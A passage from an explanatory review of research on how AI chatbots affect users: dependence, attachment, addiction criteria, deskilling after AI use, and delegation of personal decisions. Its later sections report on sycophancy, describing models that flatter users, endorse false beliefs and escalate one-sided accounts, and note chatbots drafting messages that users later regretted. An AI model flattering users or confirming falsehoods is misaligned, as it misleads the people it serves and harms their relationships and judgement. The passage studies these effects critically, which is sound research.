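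All of these people took part in paid studies, which guaranteed the AI an attentive audience. Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory, where reaching people often takes more resources than writing the message and rival views compete for their attention. That argument applies better to a propagandist who has to find an audience than to a companion chatbot whose users start the conversation themselves every evening. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, but no experiment described here tested months of daily use.

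## Dependence

Dependence on an AI system is use that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces their relationships or duties, or harms their wellbeing. It can develop without any manipulation.

Many heavy users meet neither condition. A translator who works with a chatbot for six hours a day, but forgets about it on holiday and sees her friends as often as ever, is only a frequent user. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Hours of use alone therefore cannot identify dependence.

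Reliance can also be justified. A blind man who has an app that reads his letters aloud would find it very hard to give up, but the app displaces nothing he values and spares him from asking a neighbour. If he trusted the app more than its accuracy warranted, he would be over-relying on it, but because he had misjudged its accuracy rather than because he could not break a habit.

Attachment is an emotional bond. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone who offers comfort in distress (a "safe haven") and gives a person the confidence to explore (a "secure base"). People seek to be near such a figure and suffer when separated from them. *Human-AI attachment* describes a dispute over whether researchers should apply this strict definition to bonds with AI. Under any definition, attachment can be harmless. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) accepts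 that a bond with an AI can support someone's life, and is concerned about bonds that people repeatedly struggle to adapt, with serious consequences. For example, a widow who wishes her chatbot good night and would miss it is attached, but she is dependent if she stops answering her daughter's calls because of it and cannot cut down when she tries.

Dependence can also be functional, as when a student cannot start an essay without a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) finds that existing measures mix functional dependence with emotional dependence. OpenAI's term "emotional reliance" covers only the emotional kind.

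### Behavioural addiction

Addiction is a clinical concept with stricter requirements than dependence. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* lists five features that compulsive AI use might share with substance and internet addictions: preoccupation, loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal (distress on stopping) and continued use despite harm. Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis. The closest recognised condition is probably gaming disorder, in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It requires loss of control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite harm. The pattern must also cause significant impairment and normally last at least a year.

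Researchers have written questionnaires to measure dependence on AI. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, a study of Chinese college students, starts from the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six-component model of addiction. In this model, the activity dominates the person's thoughts, alters their mood, takes up growing amounts of time, causes distress when it stops, creates conflict with other parts of life, and returns after attempts to quit. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use. It warns against calling intensive use addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control.

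A dependence scale borrowed from drug research can give high scores to people who are not dependent. For example, people might be asked whether they think about ChatGPT when they are not using it. Someone planning a work project with it would say yes, and so would someone who cannot get through dinner without checking it.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of real users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the model aloud. One group was a random sample, and the other was "power users", who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

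The researchers used a language model to label more than 3 million private conversations for emotional cues, so that staff would not read them. Five broad labels covered themes such as loneliness and potential dependence, and twenty narrower ones covered details such as a user seeking support or the model calling someone "honey".

Emotional use was highly concentrated in a small group of users. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority triggered most labels for emotional cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in over half of their conversations. An average across users would have hidden this group almost completely.

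Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became rarer, but they increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives caused the increase.

A survey of ChatGPT users drew 4,076 replies, 2,333 from a random sample and 1,743 from power users. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. Power users were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. People chose whether to answer, so the replies may not represent users in general.

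The labels describe conversations and cannot be used to diagnose users. Someone who asks for comfort on the evening after a funeral may trigger the same label as someone who has asked for it every night since spring. The study is good evidence that emotional use is rare and concentrated, but it does not show how many of the heaviest users are dependent.

### The four-week trial

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was an experiment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) offered participants 100 dollars to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study.

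The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text only, a voice with a neutral and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging personality. They also randomly assigned each person one of three tasks: discussing a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory; discussing a practical topic each day, such as learning to budget; or talking about whatever they liked. Each of the nine resulting conditions had about 109 people.

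| Outcome | Scale | First measured | Pattern among people who used the chatbot longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | At the start | Lonelier |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | At the start | Less socialising |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | After a week | More dependence |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | After a week | More problematic use |

Over the four weeks, participants on average became less lonely but also socialised less. Neither change counts as a behavioural effect as defined earlier, because the study had no group without a chatbot. The study also did not measure dependence or problematic use before the second week, so those scores cannot show any change during the first.

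In their summary of the March 2025 results, Phang and colleagues report that, at equal usage time, people with either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than text users and had less problematic use. However, people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than text users. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of these conditions.

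The earlier comparisons may mislead because the researchers assigned the voice but not the usage time, and the voice may itself affect how long people talk. Suppose an engaging voice keeps ordinary people chatting for half an hour, while only very lonely people type for that long. A comparison of half-hour users would then compare ordinary people with very lonely ones, and the voice would appear to reduce loneliness even if it didn't.

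The revised paper still finds that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by usage time, the heaviest users showed significant falls in socialising and significant rises in dependence and problematic use. Most of the others used the chatbot for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month.

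### Why heavy use may not be the cause

The study randomly assigned participants to a chatbot, but they chose how long to use it. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more.

In a hypothetical trial, 900 people are randomly assigned to nine conditions, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. In the second week, 90 of them go through a break-up. They start talking to the chatbot for 30 minutes a day instead of five, and see friends one evening less a week. These 90 people are now the heaviest tenth of users, so heavy use appears to reduce time with friends. But random assignment has put about ten of them in each condition, so average time with friends is about the same across conditions.

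Fang and colleagues found the same pattern. But it would also appear if heavy use were harmful and the choice of voice or topic barely changed how long people talked. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not separate the two explanations, because the break-ups happened later. Researchers would have to randomise how long people talk, for example by limiting half the participants to ten minutes a day.

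Both explanations may be partly true. The scoping review of mental health harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), an older study that lasted a week, found the opposite association. Participants who sent more messages had a larger fall in loneliness. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and has the same weakness, since people who find a chatbot comforting have a reason to keep sending messages.

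### Trials of warmer and colder chatbots

A larger experiment from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford gives better evidence about design. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing an interest in the user. They made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction.

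The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday over four weeks. They also randomised the subject (personal matters or UK politics) and whether the model could remember earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The figures are averages over the month, except for the last row, which is from the end of the study. All scales run from 0 to 100.

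| Outcome | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it, for example by acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it increased faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which also occurs in addiction, when people keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of the increase may have been an ordinary reaction to an ending.

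Warmth had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals make a large average effect over four weeks unlikely in either direction. People assigned to personal conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

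Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their wanting and liking had changed. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of them, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. But about a quarter of participants would show this pattern if their scores drifted at random, because two measures that can each rise or fall make four combinations.

The comparison between versions is more informative. Roughly 25% of people who used a warm version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those who used a cold one, which is one additional person for every 23. When the warm version also discussed personal matters, it was one additional person for every 11. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and the first result had a p-value of 0.025. This is reasonable evidence that design affects how many people show the pattern, but the pattern falls well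 short of a diagnosis.

Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting, and the warmest version put people off. A developer could therefore make an extremely warm chatbot more habit-forming by making it less warm. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little below the peak.

In both trials, chatbot design had little effect on average loneliness after a month. Kirk and colleagues found that design clearly affected attachment, while Fang and colleagues found no effect on dependence. Kirk and colleagues' British trial could detect smaller differences because it had about 400 people per version and fixed the length of sessions. It also measured milder outcomes, such as sadness at the end of a chat, which is much more common than dependence.

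Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect, or a large one confined to a few people.

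### How close the evidence comes to addiction

The studies measure some of the clinical features much better than others.

| Feature of addiction | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions (Kirk and colleagues) | Whether such thoughts crowd out other things |
| Loss of control | Questionnaire on problematic use (Fang and colleagues) | Observed failures to cut down |
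| Tolerance | None, as Kirk and colleagues fixed the length of sessions | Whether people need more to get the same effect |
| Withdrawal | Sadness when conversations end (Kirk and colleagues) | Lasting distress after access stops |
| Continued use despite harm | Worse outcomes among heavy users (Fang and colleagues) | Proof that use caused the harm |

Withdrawal has the most suggestive evidence from outside the laboratory. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role play, users reported grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares these reactions to withdrawal, but accepts that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. People also grieve when a friend moves abroad, and that grief is not usually considered withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects* similarly argues that distress at suddenly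 losing a source of support may be an expected response and a matter for consumer protection. To tell grief from addiction, researchers would need to know whether users had tried and failed to stop using the app before the change.

Reviews of this research are cautious. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss* (2026), a systematic review of what happens when companion AIs change or disappear, concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) found eight studies of emotional dependence, only three of which measured it through attachment. Studies that report "dependence" can therefore have measured different things, such as an emotional bond or a habit.

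The evidence that users become attached to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that they become addicted, at least if attachment means comfort, closeness and distress at separation. It is less clear that a chatbot can also be a secure base, because that would require evidence that having one makes people more confident in exploring the world. If users gave up evenings with friends to talk to a chatbot, that would suggest the opposite.

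A safety category can include dependence on AI systems before psychiatrists agree on whether it is a disorder. A person who has twice tried to stop using an AI system, and who misses work because of late-night conversations with it, meets the definition of dependence whether or not a diagnostic manual lists the condition. The clinical debate affects what developers and journalists can claim about such a person, and whether a questionnaire score is enough to count them as dependent.

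### Users' own accounts

Some people describe losing control of their chatbot use. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. Others felt manipulated or abandoned after an update changed their companion. Some described rebuilding their routines with exercise and time with other people after deleting their apps.

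Zhu and colleagues used language models to help sort the posts into themes, and placed 38.57% under "self-regulation difficulties". The published counts for all themes total 1,185 posts, about half the number collected, so this share is 457 posts. Of these, 176 concerned addiction, dependency or the displacement of relationships, and 153 relapse, recovery and support. The rest dealt with coping strategies and harm to mental health.

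The percentage is almost no evidence of how common dependence is, because people join a forum about chatbot addiction when they think they have a problem, and contented users have no reason to post there. The paper also applied the addiction theme broadly. One of its examples is a user asking whether chatbots help people or make things worse over time, which anyone might ask.

Other researchers have directly compared such posts with the clinical criteria. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia study that checked Reddit posts against six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports on a Drexel University study of 318 posts by teenagers, some of whom described conflict, withdrawal and relapse.

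These posts can describe a year of trying to quit and relapsing, whereas participants in a four-week experiment with a fixed daily session have no chance to do either. The posts are good evidence that some users experience their own use as compulsive, but they cannot establish that the chatbot caused the loneliness or distress that users often describe in the same post.

### Reports of severe outcomes

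The most serious claims concern psychosis, self-harm and suicide. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), an October news article, describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The paper links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts, but also mentions possible benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness.

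According to the article's headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. The paper draws on existing research, so it can support a causal claim only as strongly as those studies do. Their evidence on psychosis is limited. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) identifies case reports and conceptual papers as the most direct evidence, including one report of a first episode of psychosis after immersive chatbot use.

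A case report can show that something is possible and suggest how it happened, but not how often it happens or whether the person would have fallen ill anyway. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group of 700 million people would have about 63,000 suicides a year even if chatbots affected none of them, and many of those who died would have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand. This does not rule out that a chatbot contributed in a particular case. A transcript in which it encourages self-harm is evidence of a dangerous output, whether or not the user was dependent.

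Press coverage cannot fill the gap, because newspapers select the worst cases. Chung and colleagues (2026) analysed media reports of psychiatric harm linked to generative AI and found that these concentrate on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. They call for structured safety surveillance. To be useful, that surveillance would also have to count people who used a chatbot just as heavily, in similar distress, and came to no harm.

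## Changed habits, skills and judgement

An AI system can change what people do even if they never grow attached to it and nobody is trying to influence them. The man in the opening case asked his chatbot what to cook and how to word a message to his sister, and it answered. If he is now worse at deciding these things alone, or doubts that he can, the likely reason is that help was always available.

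### Checking less and practising less

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output or help more often than its quality warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or over evidence against it. This bias can develop when a tool is nearly always right. Checking its answers rarely reveals an error and starts to feel like wasted effort, so the user checks fewer of them and misses the occasional mistake. The user may also overlook problems that the tool fails to flag, having come to assume that it would flag any that existed. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a survey in which office workers described putting less effort into analysing problems and more into managing the AI's output, particularly when they had high confidence in it.

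Accepting most of a good tool's answers is often sensible. Suppose a tool makes five errors in 100 reports, and its user would make ten working alone. Accepting everything halves the errors. But if the user can spot four in five of the tool's mistakes, checking every report would leave only one error, and checking half of them would leave three. Now suppose the user's skill fades until they spot only two in five. Even if they check every report, three errors remain, as many as a skilled user leaves by checking half. (All these numbers are invented.)

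An expert who stops practising a skill may lose it, which is called deskilling, and a beginner who never practises may not acquire it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on a distinction from the psychology of learning between performance, which is how well people do while practising, and learning, which is what they can still do later and under different conditions. Recalling a method, noticing a mistake and correcting it make practice slower and more frustrating, but they are also part of how a skill forms. An assistant that takes over these steps can therefore improve performance while reducing learning.

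### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

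Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, and the date of each examination determined whether doctors used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

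Budzyń and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison, with no group of doctors who went without AI throughout. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations for the remaining drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

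A larger Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

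| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds at the start (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish one, where the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Some of them performed few examinations in the last phase, and the extra year and a half or so of practice they had by then could hide some deskilling.

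Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off after doctors stop using the tool. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' gaze travelled less across the screen when AI was on. If the Polish doctors kept looking this way on days without AI, they had changed a habit but may not have lost any skill. Differences in what the studies counted may also explain part of the gap. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have been missing mainly small growths, and the Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 mm.

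Any such carry-over would also make trials of the AI itself harder to interpret. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of this gap may exist because doctors have become used to AI and do worse without it. That depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group also used AI at other times.

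### Trials with students and programmers

People who are still learning have more to lose from missed practice, and the evidence for this group includes randomised trials. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. It took place in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Pupils practised without AI, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version of that chatbot that gave hints and withheld solutions. They all then sat an exam without help.

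Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the no-AI group on the practice problems but 17% worse in the exam (equivalent to a class averaging about 50 marks instead of 60). Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were about the same as those of pupils without AI. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning, and a school that looked only at classwork would have judged both chatbots successful. The trial's main weakness is that it covered only four sessions in one school, so it cannot show whether the loss lasts or grows over years of use.

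Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, on a Python library they had never used. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. The AI group was not significantly faster. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, it scored 4.15 points lower. That is about 15% of the available marks, though the paper reports 17%. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50% and 67%. The largest gap was in debugging, perhaps because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

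Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings. Four people who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, roughly the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and participants had been told to work as fast as possible, which encourages delegation. But the experiment may understate the effect of current tools. Composing a question takes some thought, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which require fewer questions.

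It has become hard to measure what people do without AI. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, about a third of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a real comparison group.

#### Later trials

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

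The comparison was not quite fair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with an AI could pass that test without knowing any fractions. In the second trial, they fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the gap in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. The six-point gap is better evidence, and it came from a session of about 15 minutes.

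Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The control group had just had more practice, and the AI group may have lost patience when the answers stopped coming. Participants earned the same regardless of how well they did, so they had little reason to persist. The drop was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, although here too, people had chosen how to use the tool.

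AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. Students who had access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, which would put the average student in that group ahead of about 61% of those who had no access. A week later the gain was smaller. It lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them.

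Fan describes an even larger benefit from reversing the roles, so that people do the task while an AI assesses and guides them. In a trial with 968 people, participants who practised replying to others with empathy in this way improved by 0.98 standard deviations. In another trial, with 120 people, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. Across this research, people tend to learn more when they do the thinking themselves. Fan cautions that this explanation is not yet established, because researchers have randomly assigned the type of assistance but never how much thinking people do.

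Larger studies have to rely on records of ordinary use. Stromberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. They found that generative AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by about a third, but lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026 that FutureEd discusses, used 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. According to Fan's summary, after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their later results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. This split is fairly strong evidence that AI was the cause, because a general decline in ability or effort would have lowered both.

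### Handing over personal decisions

People can also stop using their judgement about their own lives. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to answer a text from someone they are dating, and send the message it writes. If they get an unexpected reply, they have to ask again, because the message they sent was not really their own. After enough of these exchanges, they are following a plan that they did not make and could not explain.

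*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these distortions. They also counted conversations with signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting a message.

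| Kind of distortion | What the user does | Most common form | Conversations with signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Comes to hold false beliefs | The AI confirms what the user already suspects | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | Leaves moral judgements to the AI | The AI passes verdicts on other people's character | None found |
| Action | Leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The AI writes complete messages that the user appears to send | 0.018% |

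Severe potential for distorting reality, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Rates varied greatly by topic, so an overall average hides where the problem is concentrated, as it does with emotional use of ChatGPT. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

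Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, acting on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Most users with false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held them.

These rates are rough. A language model did the classifying, and although over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The study also didn't compare what users did with what they would have done without a chatbot. People who let a chatbot write their break-up message might otherwise have asked a friend or sent something worse.

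The researchers also examined each conversation in isolation. They rate action distortion as "severe" only when a user outsources many decisions across different parts of life. The man in the opening case does this, but in dozens of short chats about dinner, invitations and his sister, each of which would probably be rated as mild or as no distortion at all.

### Agreement that hardens a view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of truth or the user's interest. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. Its effects can build up over a conversation. For example, a user describes a quarrel with a colleague from one side, and the model agrees that the colleague was unfair. More confident now, the user calls the colleague a bully, and the model agrees again. Each reply responds to a slightly more extreme account than the last, and nobody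 gives the colleague's side. Sharma and colleagues found this kind of escalation in most groups of conversations where the AI might be distorting the user's picture of reality, and few users tested their beliefs against the facts.

Experiments give better evidence of cause. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people who received advice about a conflict from a sycophantic model with people who received it from a less agreeable one. The sycophantic advice made participants significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. It was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain the effect, although this part of the analysis was exploratory. The effects appeared across a broad range of people, so they do not seem to be confined to vulnerable or inexperienced users.

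The experiments measured what people were willing to do, and the research on petitions and donations found that changes in attitude poorly predict what people actually do. Some participants who refused to apologise in the experiment may have apologised at home. The experiments also compared two kinds of AI advice, so some of the difference may come from the less agreeable model softening people's views rather than the sycophantic model hardening them.

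Users preferred the advice that made them less conciliatory. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average in conversations with signs that users had actually come to believe something false. It was well below average in those with signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own, since these signs often included regret.

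Ratings like these come only from people who choose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. The ratings still give developers reason to be wary of training models on user approval. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not reduce such answers, though it did not substantially increase them either. Training with such a model might not make disempowering answers much more common, but it would not eliminate them.

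### When losing a skill matters

Hardly anyone would mind if an accountant could no longer do long division, because calculators almost never get a sum wrong, every phone has one, and few people value long division for itself. It is more serious if an airline pilot can no longer fly by hand, because an autopilot can disconnect when its sensors fail, and the pilot then has to take over at once, possibly in bad weather. The more reliable the autopilot, the less practice pilots get in normal service, so airlines have their crews practise emergencies in simulators.

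Losing a skill to a tool can be harmful if the tool can fail and the person must then take over, or if the skill matters for its own sake. Sharma and colleagues do not consider it disempowering to lose the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS. If GPS fails, a driver can stop and ask the way, but for a sailor alone in mid-ocean the same lost skill could be fatal.

| Skill | Can the tool fail? | Must the person step in? | Does it matter for its own sake? |
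|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant's long division | Hardly ever | No, another calculator will do | Rarely |
| A pilot's manual flying | Yes | Yes, immediately | To some pilots |
| A doctor's eye for adenomas | Yes, it can miss them | Yes, whenever the AI misses one or is off | Mainly for the patient's sake |
| A programmer's debugging | Yes | Yes, if nobody else checks the code | To some programmers |
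| Deciding whether to apologise to a friend | Yes, it hears one side | Yes, the friendship is the user's | Yes |

Even a calculator is less safe to rely on than it looks. If an accountant types an extra zero, the result will be wrong, and only someone with a rough idea of the answer will notice. Assessing whether a tool can fail therefore has to include mistakes in using it. Pupils also need arithmetic to learn algebra, so a calculator that does an accountant no harm may hold back a twelve-year-old.

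For programmers, how much it matters to lose a skill depends on the skill. Forgetting a library's exact commands is much like forgetting long division, because the AI can supply them and errors usually show up quickly. Debugging is more like manual flying, which people need when the automation fails. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind on debugging. As AI writes more code, people may have to step in less often, but they will have had less practice when they do. Shen and Tamkin worry that people with weaker coding skills will find it harder to supervise increasingly capable systems.

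The third condition applies even to a tool that never fails. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. The man in the opening case could always let a chatbot choose his dinners and lose little. But if it also decides what he says to his sister, she is no longer really hearing from him, even if the messages are kinder than his own would have been.

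## Whether accuracy, bias and security already cover these effects

A developer who already tests a chatbot for accuracy, bias and security could reasonably ask what another category would add. Many manipulative replies are also false, and over-reliance does the most damage when the machine is wrong, so better accuracy might deal with both. The argument for a separate category has four premises:

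1. Behavioural effects can be harmful.
2. Some of that harm would remain even if a system were perfectly accurate, unbiased and secure.
3. The remaining effects have enough in common to be handled together.
4. Naming them as a category changes what developers test.

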